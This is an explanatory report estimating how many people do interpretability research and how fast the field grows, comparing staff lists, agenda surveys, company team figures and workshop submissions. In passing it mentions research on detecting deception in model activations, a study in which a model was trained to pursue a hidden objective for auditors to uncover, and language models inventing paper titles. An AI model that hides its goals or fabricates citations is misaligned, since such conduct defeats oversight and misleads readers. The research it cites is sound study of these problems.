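# How many interpretability researchers there are, and how fast the field is growing

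## Interpretability research and the units used to count it

Interpretability is research that explains what a trained machine-learning model computes, or why it gives a particular output. Nobody keeps a register of the people who do this work, and estimates of their number vary widely. One 2025 count found about 120 people working at organisations devoted to interpretability. A year later, roughly 700 people were first authors of papers submitted to a single workshop, although it took papers only on mechanistic interpretability, which is one part of the field.

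Much of the disagreement comes from counting different units, such as employees, full-time posts, authors, submitted papers or trainees. These counts may grow at different rates.

### What an interpretability researcher does

These models are mostly neural networks, the kind of system behind current chatbots. A large network consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. The network combines them with a prompt through simple arithmetic to produce an answer, and the intermediate results are called activations. Researchers can read all of these numbers, but they don't know what the numbers mean, as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

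In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gives an example from Anthropic, the AI company he runs. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model answers "Austin". It might have memorised the pairing of the two cities, or it might work out the state first. To find out, researchers record the model's activations as it answers and search them for features, which are combinations of neurons that respond to one recognisable concept. Anthropic's team found that a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin", so the model does work out the state first. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature and observe how the output changes, which helps to distinguish a feature that causes the output from one that merely accompanies it.

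*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the general procedure as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, then test the proposal. This work is slow. Amodei reported that, when he wrote, Anthropic had found only a small number of chains of features, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

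Many interpretability researchers do less ambitious work. Some use probes, which are simple statistical tests, often just linear regressions, that estimate from a model's activations whether some piece of information is present, such as whether a user's request is harmful. Nanda thinks probes need little enough computation to run every time a commercial model answers. The large teams have also moved toward practical work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and six others, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team long aimed at a full account of a network's mechanisms. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within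 18 months, including investigations of why a model misbehaved.

### Where mechanistic interpretability sits

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of interpretability that studies a network's weights and activations to find how it computes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists it alongside three other approaches. Behavioural work treats the model as a black box and compares inputs with outputs. Attributional work estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the result. Much of what is called explainable AI is behavioural or attributional. Concept-based work is top-down, in that researchers start with a high-level idea such as honesty and search for it in the network's internal representations. Mechanistic work is bottom-up, starting with neurons and connections and building up to the causal steps that turn an input into an output.

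Practitioners often use a looser definition. Nanda's is "using the internals of a model to understand it", and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) took an "expansive view", inviting any paper that improves people's ability to do so. Much concept-based work also fits this definition. Researchers disagree about where the boundary lies, and the choice can change the count substantially.

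Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, as distinct from work on policy and governance. Interpretability only partly overlaps with it. Bereska and Gavves treat a strong safety motive as one of the characteristics of the mechanistic approach, and a researcher who looks for signs of deception in a model's activations belongs to both fields. But Amodei also points to uses in mortgage lending, where the law can require a lender to explain a decision, and in biology, where scientists want to know what a model has learned about proteins. People who work on these uses may never think of their work as AI safety. A figure for technical AI safety is therefore a poor substitute for a figure for interpretability, because it includes many people who do other safety work and excludes interpretability researchers with other aims.

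### The units

Employees are the most obvious thing to count. This means listing the organisations in the field and adding up their relevant staff. It works well for a start-up that does only interpretability, but badly for a university department, where interpretability researchers work alongside colleagues with other interests. It also tends to miss independent researchers altogether. Amodei describes the field as including company teams, specialised firms, nonprofits, academics and independents, and only some of these people are listed on a staff page.

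A person may also work on the subject for only part of the week. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full working time, so two people at half time make one FTE. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated about 400 FTE for a related but wider field. FTEs are useful for estimating how much work gets done, but they don't show how many people have the skill. Calculating them also requires knowing how much time each person spends on the subject. Few people outside an organisation know this about its staff, so an FTE figure often includes guesses that readers can mistake for measurements.

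Counting authors brings academics back in, but it also includes students who wrote one paper and left, and it misses company staff whose work stays internal. The result depends heavily on which authors qualify. The review by Sharkey and colleagues has more than twenty authors, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the nonprofit EleutherAI, Harvard, MIT and elsewhere. It adds all of them to the field if every author counts, but only one person if the count is limited to first authors. First authorship usually goes to the person who did most of the work on a paper, so counting only first authors is stricter, but it leaves out supervisors, as well as engineers who contribute to many papers but lead none.

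Submissions are papers sent to a conference or workshop, whether or not the reviewers accept them. They are easy to count exactly, but the total is not a count of researchers, because one person can send several papers and the same project can be submitted to more than one venue. The 2025 workshop welcomed papers already under review at NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference that hosted it. The call for the next edition, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), invited work at any stage and described the event as non-archival, which means that authors can normally publish the same work elsewhere later. A submission is good evidence that someone did some work on the subject, but weak evidence that they do it for a living. Attendance, which Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* puts at over 600 in 2025, is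 even weaker evidence, because people can attend out of curiosity.

Another unit is trainees, meaning people on fellowships, in courses or under a mentor. Their number indicates how many people might enter the field, but it leaves out anyone who learned the subject in an ordinary doctorate and includes people who try the work and go back to something else.

Estimates of the size of the AI safety field depend heavily on what is counted. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an older attempt at an estimate, compares several overlapping lists. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and 37 of them worked on the subject full time. A review of 2019 literature covered about 110 researchers. A mailing group had 400 members, nearly all of them junior, and the raw total in one public database was 778. The highest figure is 21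 times the lowest, but the figures don't necessarily conflict, because the lists count different groups.

### Stock, flow and doubling time

The stock is the number of people in the field at one time, and the flow is the number who enter or leave in a period. If a field has 500 people at the start of a year, and 150 enter while 50 leave, it ends the year with 600, which is growth of 20%. Counting only the entrants would give 30%.

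Trainee numbers count people trained over a period, but readers can easily mistake them for the number working in the field. In another interview, 80,000 Hours noted that Nanda had mentored about 50 people over four years, or 12 to 13 a year. That is a large contribution from one mentor if most of them stayed, but it doesn't mean that 50 more people work in the field today. Author counts depend on the length of the window, because more people publish over five years than over one, even in a field that isn't growing.

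Growth rates need a common scale before anyone can compare them. If a quantity grows at a constant annual rate r, then after t years it has multiplied by (1 + r)^t. The doubling time T is the value of t at which this factor reaches 2, which gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r).

One analysis found that the number of staff in technical AI safety as a whole grew 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. At that rate, the doubling time is T = 0.693 / 0.191, or about 3.6 years.

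The workshop gives a very different result. Its submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026, a factor of 5.6. That is a factor of √5.6 ≈ 2.37 a year, or 137% annual growth, and the doubling time is T = 0.693 / 0.861 ≈ 0.80 years, a little under ten months. The paper deadlines were 29 May 2024 for the first edition, hosted by the ICML conference (ICML, 2024), and 8 May 2026 for the latter. They are three weeks short of two years apart, which reduces the doubling time to about 9.4 months.

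The 21% annual growth rate describes people across all of technical AI safety over fifteen years, including a long slow start, while the 137% rate describes documents in one part of interpretability over two years. At 21% a year, 120 staff would become about 310 after five years. The faster rate cannot last, because it would take the workshop from 801 submissions to about 59,000 in 2031, more than anyone could review.

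Comparing two published estimates can also mislead about growth. Hilton's estimate of 400 FTE replaced an earlier figure of 300, but some or all of that increase of a third could come from counting people who were already in the field and had been missed.

### Why people want the number

Hilton made his estimate to judge neglectedness, a term that career advisers and some philanthropic funders use for how little effort a problem receives relative to its importance. They reason that the first people to work on a problem take the most promising tasks, so one more person adds more to a field of 100 than to a field of 10,000. For a funder, paying for another ten practitioners is a substantial step if interpretability has a hundred or so, but if it has thousands of capable academics, the funder might do better to influence what they work on.

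The other reason is to compare the field's progress with that of AI itself. Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and asks for many more academic and independent researchers to join. He thought it likely that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose faults in models within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful systems would arrive sooner. Headcount is only an indirect measure of progress in this race, because a field can double its numbers without doubling its findings, but it is one of the few inputs an outsider can try to count.

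### The two main answers

Interpretability looks like a small profession if one counts only people with jobs at organisations devoted to it. There are somewhat over a hundred of them, and growth is steady but modest. Counting authors instead gives a large academic field, with many hundreds of people and a doubling time of under a year. Informal descriptions fall in between. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Nanda, the host described growth from a handful of people five years earlier to "potentially hundreds".

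Both views can be right because they are based on counting different things. They differ first on whether a researcher must have a dedicated post. Most staff lists leave out a doctoral student who spends three years studying the internals of language models, though that student may well do as much research as an employee.

Whether to count researchers by purpose is harder to decide. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that at least some academic work on current systems would probably help make later, more general ones safe, whatever the researchers intended. It also gives the objection that most of this work does not address the later systems at all. That objection doesn't matter for counting the people who understand neural networks from the inside, but it may determine which researchers a funder concerned with catastrophic risk should count.

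People still disagree about whether a rise in papers means that more people are doing the research or that the same people are writing more. If a researcher with an AI coding assistant now submits three papers where she used to submit one, the number of papers grows without anyone new joining the field.

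## The low estimate: staff of dedicated organisations

The figure of about 120 people comes from the work of Stephen McAleese, who has twice listed technical AI safety organisations and estimated the number of staff at each. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) gives a total of about 300 full-time equivalents, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives about 600. Neither post was meant to count interpretability researchers, but the 2025 list sorts organisations by subject, so readers can add up the interpretability rows.

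### The case for counting employers

A list of employers is easy to check. Anyone who doubts a row can count the names on the organisation's staff page, and people who work there can point out errors, as several of McAleese's readers did. To find a mistake in a count of authors, an outsider would usually have to repeat the whole search.

The method also suits anyone who wants to judge how neglected the field is, as McAleese did. It counts people who have a job in the field and will probably still work in it next year, including company researchers who rarely publish.

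Mistakes in individual rows also partly cancel. If McAleese guesses too high for one group and too low for another, the total may still be about right. This only helps with random errors, though. Missing a group always lowers the total, so omissions don't cancel each other out.

### The 2022 count

For the 2022 list, McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. As evidence about each organisation, he trusted staff pages most, followed by answers from people who worked there, the number of distinct authors on its publications, and finally LinkedIn's estimate of its staff numbers.

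He named 21 organisations and research groups, with 197 technical staff between them. He put another 80 people under "Other", which covered independent researchers, trainees and graduate students. The total was 277, which he rounded to 300.

For the "Other" row, McAleese first counted authors on the Alignment Forum. A reader, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that most of the year's top authors already worked at organisations on the list, so McAleese looked up everyone who had posted on the forum in about six months and arrived at 80. Readers' comments also led him to cut his figure for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic research centre, from 30 to 25.

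McAleese gave a range of 99 to 558 around the total. The endpoints are the sums of the lower and upper bounds for each row, so the range assumes that every row could be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 200 to 375. The wider range may still be more appropriate, because a definition that is too strict or too loose would skew many rows in the same direction.

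To estimate growth, he assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from zero staff when it started to its size in 2022. An exponential curve fitted to the resulting totals rose by 28% a year and predicted 484 technical staff for 2025.

### The 2025 count

The 2025 post originally listed 70 organisations with 645 FTEs. Three had closed or stopped technical work, which left 620 active FTEs. A reader then noticed that Apart Research, which runs hackathons, was listed twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese called this a mistake, and the corrected list includes Apart once, with 30 FTEs.

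The corrected totals are 629 FTEs, of which 604 are active. A copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, still gives the old figures of 645 and 620. The corrected table also still shows 645 as its total, although its rows add up to 629. The better figure for active FTEs is 604, but it differs from 620 by less than 3%, which matters much less than the other problems with the count.

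McAleese found the organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, then visited their websites. He estimated the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, making what he called "an intuitive guess". The numbers look like guesses, because 20 of the 25 figures for organisations with ten or more staff are multiples of five.

He compared the new total with the old model's prediction of 484 and found the prediction about 20% too low. Some of that gap may reflect wider coverage rather than faster growth, since he acknowledged in a reply that the 2025 list includes more organisations.

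Matching the lists row by row separates the two effects. The organisations named in 2022 had 197 staff then, and those still active in 2025 have 223. (This treats Vincent Conitzer's group as the Carnegie Mellon lab on the older list.) Anthropic grew from 15 to 40 and Apart grew from 4 to 30, but CHAI fell from 25 to 10, and several groups closed or dropped out. Another 238 people work at organisations that started in 2023 or later. The other 143 work at groups that, according to their starting dates, already existed in 2022 but had no row of their own on the older list. One of these is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which has 20 staff and a starting date of 2018.

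So most of the increase comes from new organisations, and surprisingly little from established ones. Better coverage also explains some of it. People at the 143-strong set of older groups may have been doing the same work in 2022, and McAleese may already have counted a few of them under "Other".

### The interpretability rows

McAleese gives each organisation one category. Ten of them are in the interpretability category:

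| Organisation | Started | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **122** |

That is about a fifth of the active total, whether one uses 604 or 620. Anthropic and Goodfire, a start-up, together employ 57% of these people, so an error in either row would change the result more than leaving out several of the small groups. The two university groups, led by Bau and Tegmark, have only 17 people.

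Giving each organisation a single category causes the largest distortion. McAleese counted all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers and none of the 30 at Google DeepMind, which he put under miscellaneous technical safety. Yet Google DeepMind has an interpretability team, the one whose change of direction Smith, Nanda and colleagues described. When a reader asked how he had counted the large companies, McAleese gave that team as an example of the people he meant to include. Its members are in his total of 604 but not in the 122 he counted under interpretability.

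It's harder to tell who the 40 people at Anthropic are. The design of the list implies that they are all of the company's technical safety staff, in which case some of them must do other safety work and the interpretability figure is too high. If McAleese mainly meant the interpretability team, the interpretability figure may be reasonable, but the list leaves out most of Anthropic's other safety researchers.

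Removing Anthropic from the total of 122 gives 82, while adding all of Google DeepMind's 30 gives 152. Neither is a sensible estimate, but they show how much the total depends on the categories chosen for two companies. The total also leaves out any interpretability researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that contributed to the review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, has five people listed under safety of large language models. The institute has 50, all listed under evaluations, which are tests of what models can do and how they behave.

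The 2025 list also leaves out independent researchers, because it has no "Other" row. In 2022 that row added about 41% to the staff of the named organisations. If the same proportion held for interpretability in 2025, the total would be about 170. This adjustment is rough, because the 2025 list already includes some academics who would have been under "Other" before, and nobody has shown that interpretability has the usual share of independent researchers.

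### How the list produces a growth rate

McAleese fitted exponential curves to the period from 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 24% a year in the number of technical organisations and 21% in their FTEs. But his table has only one staff figure for each organisation, its size at the time of the count. To get a series going back to 2010, he assumed that each organisation had always been that size. The total for year t is then

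N(t) = Σ sᵢ, summed over the organisations i active in year t,

where sᵢ is the present size of organisation i, or the single figure listed for one that has closed. Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in the table and a starting date of 2010, so the model gives it 30 in 2010 and in every year since.

McAleese confirmed this in his replies, and the published table supports it. Adding up the corrected rows by starting date gives 50 FTEs in 2010, 108 in 2016, 264 in 2021, 386 in 2022 and 604 in 2025. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the yearly totals gives a slope of about 0.19, or growth of 21% a year. The same calculation with the number of organisations gives 24%. Both of his growth rates therefore follow from when organisations opened and closed, and don't measure how fast any of them hired.

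This makes the early totals too high. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people had been doing this research, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 for that year was too high. His 2022 post also cites lower estimates that other people made at the time: about 30 people in 2017, about 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021, compared with 110, 154 and 264 in the series built from the 2025 table. The older estimates used different and probably narrower definitions, but a gap this large is hard to explain by definitions alone. If the early totals are too high, the calculated growth rate since then is too low.

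The effect on interpretability is worse, because the category has only ten organisations and six of them started in 2024. McAleese suggested that a more realistic model might start every organisation with one person and have it grow in a straight line. The following table applies both assumptions to the ten interpretability rows:

| Year | Always at present size | Straight line from one person |
|---|---|---|
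| 2021 | 40 | 1 |
| 2022 | 57 | 13 |
| 2023 | 65 | 29 |
| 2024 | 122 | 53 |
| 2025 | 122 | 122 |

The number of interpretability staff didn't grow between 2024 and 2025 if we assume constant sizes, but more than doubled if we assume straight-line growth. Both columns come from the same ten numbers, so we can't tell from the list how fast the field grew in its most recent year.

The zero is an artefact, because no organisation in the category has a 2025 starting date. In the full data, one reader thought that the curves for technical safety were levelling off in 2025. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data didn't yet include organisations that would start later in the year. This is a fair point, but under his assumption, even a complete year of data would show no growth if existing organisations did all the hiring.

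The two lists together offer better evidence than the curve, because McAleese estimated the 2022 sizes in 2022. The simplest comparison is between the headline totals, 300 and 620, which implies growth of 27% a year. It isn't like for like, however, since the 300 includes the 80 people under "Other". Changing what goes into the comparison changes the answer a great deal:

| Comparison for all technical AI safety | 2022 | 2025 | Growth a year |
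|---|---|---|---|
| Headline totals | 300 | 620 | 27% |
| Present sizes carried back to 2022 | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| Organisations on both lists, including closures | 197 | 223 | 4% |
| Named organisations only | 197 | 604 | 45% |
| Named organisations, plus the older groups missing from the 2022 list | 340 | 604 | 21% |

The bottom two rows are probably the most useful. Both use the 2022 estimates wherever those exist, and they differ only in how they treat the 143 people at older groups that were not on the first list. Growth is 45% if those groups had no staff in 2022, and 21% if they already had all their present staff. If McAleese's 2022 estimates were about right, the true figure for the listed organisations is probably between the two. The lower figure matches his fitted curve only by coincidence.

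Interpretability staff seem to have grown faster than 21% a year. McAleese put all of Anthropic's technical safety staff at 15 in 2022, whereas the constant-size series gives the company 40 that year. Bau's and Tegmark's groups together had between zero and their present 17 people. That makes 15 to 32 people in 2022, and reaching 122 by 2025 would take growth of roughly 55% to 100% a year. However, McAleese had low confidence in the Anthropic figure and gave a range of 5 to 40. At the top of that range, and with the university groups at their present size, growth would be only 29% a year. Still, the evidence points to growth well above 21%, and the impression of slow growth comes mostly from applying a rate for all of technical safety to one of its younger parts.

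The 21% figure leaves out hiring at existing organisations, so it can't show whether safety research is growing more slowly than work on making AI more capable. A reader of the 2025 post compared it with growth of perhaps 30% to 40% a year among people who do that work, and concluded that safety research was growing somewhat more slowly. That may be true, but it would need a growth rate that includes hiring at existing organisations to support it.

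### Who is missing

The most detailed objection came from a reader who works at CHAI, who argued in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that McAleese had measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". That count leaves out the many people who do safety research at institutions that don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations, especially universities. It also includes some employees of safety organisations who do other work, but the reader expected the omissions to be larger.

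McAleese listed CHAI, for example, at 10 FTEs, while the reader estimated 18 technical FTEs, after allowing for people on the centre's website who don't work on safety. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. These are only two rows, and readers are more likely to complain when a figure for their own employer is too low. But both corrections were at least a third of the listed figure, which suggests that individual rows can be far off even for well-known organisations.

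The only Chinese entry on the technical list is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 people. The CHAI reader pointed out that the list omitted many other Chinese groups, including at least one that explicitly calls its work AI safety, and suggested looking at American university programmes that use the label "responsible AI". Another commenter thought that dozens of organisations were missing.

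McAleese agreed that he was using the staff of safety organisations as a stand-in for the whole field. He gave the example of a language-model researcher who splits their time between safety and other work and so isn't counted. He said he might add an "Other" category, and promised to include organisations that readers had named. The CHAI reader replied that the count also misses some researchers who work almost entirely on safety but don't use the label or belong to a safety organisation.

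The objection matters even more for interpretability, because researchers with aims other than safety have no reason to appear on such a list. McAleese himself wrote in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a 2024 discussion thread, that he suspected the number of people working on AI safety had grown faster in academia than at new organisations in the effective altruism movement. If so, a count based on organisations understates the field's growth as well as its size.

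One reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. The 2022 post showed fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, but the 2025 post showed more than 100 for the same year. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, he is probably missing many today, and the true total could be 50% to 100% higher than his current count. For interpretability, that would mean about 180 to 240 people instead of 122.

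The evidence for this argument is weak. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed his assumption about how they grow. For 2016, the changed assumption explains nearly all of the increase. Only 9 of the 108 people in the newer series belong to groups missing from his older growth model. The others are there because he now counts organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind at full size in 2016. The 2025 total may well be too low by half, but the direct evidence for this is the missing groups and the corrections from staff.

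McAleese doesn't seem to have repeated the count in 2026. The nearest substitute is a count by the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai, which covers only four companies and uses a much broader idea of safety. Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 people in safety roles at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic, which called that figure too low. The column gives no separate figure for interpretability.

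## Estimates by research agenda and by company team

McAleese's figure of 122 can be compared with two other sources. The first is the *Shallow review*, an annual survey that lists research agendas in technical AI safety, meaning lines of work with a shared aim and method, and gives a rough number of full-time equivalents for most of them. Because it counts people by agenda instead of employer, it can include university researchers whom no safety organisation employs. The second is what AI companies have said about their own interpretability teams. These figures cover fewer people, but they sometimes come from someone who can count the team directly.

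### How the agenda figures are made

A researcher writing as Gavin compiled the first edition of this review in 2023, partly to show roughly how many people were working on each idea. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) updated it, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), from Gavin's organisation Arb Research, is the third edition.

The compilers collect papers and blog posts, sort them into agendas, and write a short entry on each agenda, listing some of the people involved and usually an FTE figure. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. They used only public information in both years, and they say they are non-specialists in almost all of the work. Arb Research explains at length how it found papers but not how it estimated staff numbers from them, so the figures probably rest largely on judgement.

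Most of the 2023 figures are single numbers, some with a question mark. Gavin used private correspondence where he could, and warned that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. The later editions mostly give ranges, which express the uncertainty better but can be too wide to be very useful. For example, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put a small theoretical project at 1 to 10 FTEs. Alex Altair, whose project it was, wrote in the comments that he would call it 2, so the upper end of the range was five times his figure.

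There is also some evidence that the entries weren't checked carefully. Arb Research used language models to extract details from papers, and after publication a reader found that one entry included invented titles for three real pieces of work and a critique that didn't seem to exist. Arb Research has since corrected the titles. These errors are a reason not to rely on a single entry, though they don't show that a model produced any of the FTE figures.

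The table gives the FTE figures for interpretability. For the first two editions, it includes a neighbouring heading on how models learn. A dash means the edition had no separate entry under these headings.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering, or mechanistic interpretability in general | 80? | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders (splitting activations into features) | – | 10–50 | 50–100 |
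| Causal abstractions (matching a network to a simpler algorithm) | ? | 1–10 | 10–30 |
| Concept-based work; in 2025, monitoring concepts | ? | 10–100 | 50–100 |
| Activation engineering (changing activations to steer a model) | ~15 | – | 20–100 |
| Learning dynamics; in 2023 and 2024, Timaeus only | 10 | 10+? | 10–50 |
| Geometry of representations; in 2024, Simplex only | – | 1–10 | 10–50 |
| EleutherAI | ~12, plus ~50 part-time volunteers | 6 | – |
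| Leap, a start-up | 5 | 1–10 | – |
| Saxe lab | – | 10–50 | – |
| Extracting latent knowledge | – | – | 20–40 |
| Lie and deception detectors | – | – | 10–50 |
| Model diffing (comparing a model before and after fine-tuning) | – | – | 10–30 |
| Data attribution (tracing behaviour to training examples) | – | – | 30–60 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | – | – | 30–60 |
| Other interpretability | – | – | 30–60 |
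| Human inductive biases | – | – | 4 |

### Why the ranges can't simply be added

The 2025 column adds up to 384–934 FTEs, three to eight times as many as in McAleese's interpretability rows, but this sum counts some people more than once.

The 2024 compilers called an agenda "an odd unit", because one agenda can span several teams and one researcher can work on several agendas. The sum would be sound if the compilers had split each person's time between agendas, but Arb Research doesn't describe doing this.

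The problem is clearest in Arb Research's entries for pragmatic and other interpretability, which list the same ten people and the same range, 30 to 60. The ten include Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, so the names are not a staff list. In 2023, Gavin listed activation engineering twice, with about 15 FTEs under interpretability and about 20 under model editing. The two entries had the same list of outputs and shared two names, so although they add up to 35, the true number may have been little more than 20.

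The names allow a rough estimate of the overlap. Across the 14 interpretability entries for 2025, Arb Research lists 125 names, belonging to 102 different people. Nanda appears in five entries. If the unnamed researchers overlap to the same extent, the total would fall by 18%, to about 310 to 760. This correction may be too large, because well-known researchers may work on more agendas than doctoral students do. It may also be too small, because each list gives only "some names", so people who work on two agendas are probably often named under only one.

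The ranges are also wide. A range of 10–50 spans a factor of five, and it isn't obvious which value within it to use. The midpoint is 30, but the geometric mean, which assumes that an error by a given factor is equally likely in either direction, is 22. Over the whole column, the midpoints add up to 659 and the geometric means to about 590, before any correction for overlap. Adding the upper ends assumes that every agenda is at the top of its range, which is unlikely unless the compilers consistently guessed too low.

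The ranges alone barely constrain the size of the field, which could be anywhere from 100 FTEs, if everyone in the smaller agendas also worked on reverse engineering, to 934, if nobody worked on more than one agenda.

Still, the figures are evidence against a total as low as 122. The low ends of the agenda ranges add up to 384, so if the true total were 122, the compilers would have counted the average FTE more than three times. The people they name appear only 1.2 times on average. The low ends could be inflated, since five of them are exactly 10 and may mean little more than "a few people". But the organisation count is also likely to be lower because it includes few academics. McAleese's interpretability rows contain just 17 people at universities, while Arb Research gives data attribution 30 to 60 FTEs and lists only "various academic groups" as its funders. Several hundred FTEs therefore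 seems more likely than 122 for interpretability work connected with safety.

Even this probably leaves out much academic work. Arb Research searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and for everything by about 120 safety researchers. It also went through safety forums and some conference pages. This search could easily miss a paper on the internals of language models if the title and abstract didn't use those terms and none of the 120 researchers wrote it.

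### What the three editions say about growth

The entry for mechanistic interpretability is the only large one with a figure in every edition. It went from "80?" in 2023 to "100+" in 2024 and 100–200 in 2025. These figures imply growth of 12% to 58% a year over the two years, but they aren't directly comparable because the entry's scope changed. In 2023 it covered attempts to reconstruct a model's algorithms completely, while in 2024 it was a catch-all for "good-enough" work that overlapped with most of the section.

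The compilers changed what other rows cover. In 2024 they gave Simplex, a small research organisation, its own entry of 1–10 FTEs. In 2025 they put it in a new entry on the geometry of representations, with 10–50 FTEs. The larger figure covers a wider group, and McAleese counted two people at Simplex itself in 2025.

For the same reason, the totals can't show growth. The low ends add up to 149 FTEs in 2024 and 384 in 2025, but 154 of the 235 extra FTEs come from eight agendas with no 2024 figure in the table. The number of links in the whole review rose from about 200 in the first edition to 300 in the second and 800 in the third, which Arb Research explains by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown."

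Arb Research estimates that technical AI safety as a whole is growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the rise to 800 would have come from a more thorough search. The figure is close to McAleese's 21%, but Arb doesn't explain how it got there, so the estimate can't count as independent confirmation.

### What the companies have said

The best figure for any company team comes from Anthropic. In a recruitment post of 13 June 2024, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, it said its interpretability team had 18 members and was "growing quickly". It wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers. If it filled those seven posts and nobody left, the team would have grown by 39%, to 25 people.

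The 18 include engineers, who belong in a count of researchers at Anthropic because team members there often switch between research and engineering. The company described the borders between its teams as "porous", so people outside the 18 were probably doing some interpretability work too.

Anthropic's job advertisements give more detail about the team's structure than its size. *Team Manager, Interpretability* mentions three subteams within a "fast-growing" team. It is undated, but probably from late 2023 or the first half of 2024, because it cites Anthropic's 2023 work on sparse autoencoders and not the much larger study of May 2024. A later advertisement, *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, cites the company's 2025 work on tracing chains of features and describes a joint project with the team that does the initial training of models, but gives no headcount.

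These details help interpret the largest row in McAleese's table, the 40 people he counted at Anthropic in September 2025. If he meant the interpretability team alone, it had more than doubled in fifteen months, growing about 90% a year. That is possible for a team hiring at this pace, but well above the 39% that the advertised posts would have added. It seems more likely that some of the 40 did other safety work.

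Google DeepMind has published growth rates for its main team for technical work on existential risk. The team has two parts, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety, and mechanistic interpretability is one of several subteams in AGI Alignment. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), first posted in August 2024, reported that the whole team had grown "by 39% last year, and by 37% so far this year". The team had therefore nearly doubled since the start of 2023, growing by a factor of 1.9. The interpretability subteam may have grown faster or slower.

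When a reader asked how large the team was, one of the authors replied that "anywhere between 30 and 50 is defensible", depending on who is counted. He had calculated the growth rates using one boundary, which he called arbitrary, but he expected others to give similar results. Projected back to the end of 2023, the range becomes 22 to 36 people. Gavin's estimate for that year was about 40, so he either drew the boundary more widely or guessed too high.

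McAleese's figure of 30 for Google DeepMind looks low, since it matches the bottom of the company's own range from a year earlier. It could be right for 2025 only if he defined the team narrowly and the team had stopped growing. This supports the reader who told him that the team had more than 40 people. However, the team's size is weak evidence of how many people work on interpretability, since most of the team could be working on something else.

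*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that the same group is still the company's main one for this work and now puts more effort into "landing things in production". This shift could make interpretability staff harder to count, because someone who builds a monitor for a commercial model may use interpretability every day without publishing any research on it.

The figures for OpenAI and Goodfire come from outsiders. Arb Research lists interpretability as one of several groups within OpenAI's Safety Systems team, but doesn't give its size. The 2024 compilers had a figure of 80 for OpenAI's safety staff, which they put in quotation marks because it included many people working on offensive language and copyright. That figure would be far too high for interpretability alone. Goodfire's 29 FTEs are McAleese's estimate. Because the whole company is devoted to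 interpretability, there is no need to separate one team from the rest, though some of the start-up's staff inevitably do other jobs.

### Counting the authors of a company's papers

When a company gives no headcount, an outsider can count the names on one of its large papers. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and then tested whether investigators could discover it. The paper has 35 authors, according to the full list on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's web page *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025).

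That is almost twice the size of the team in June 2024, but not all 35 authors belonged to it. Three of them, Jan Leike, Samuel Bowman and Evan Hubinger, each lead a team that works on alignment, according to Arb Research's list of Anthropic's teams. If the interpretability team had grown only to the 25 people implied by its advertised posts, at least ten of the authors came from elsewhere.

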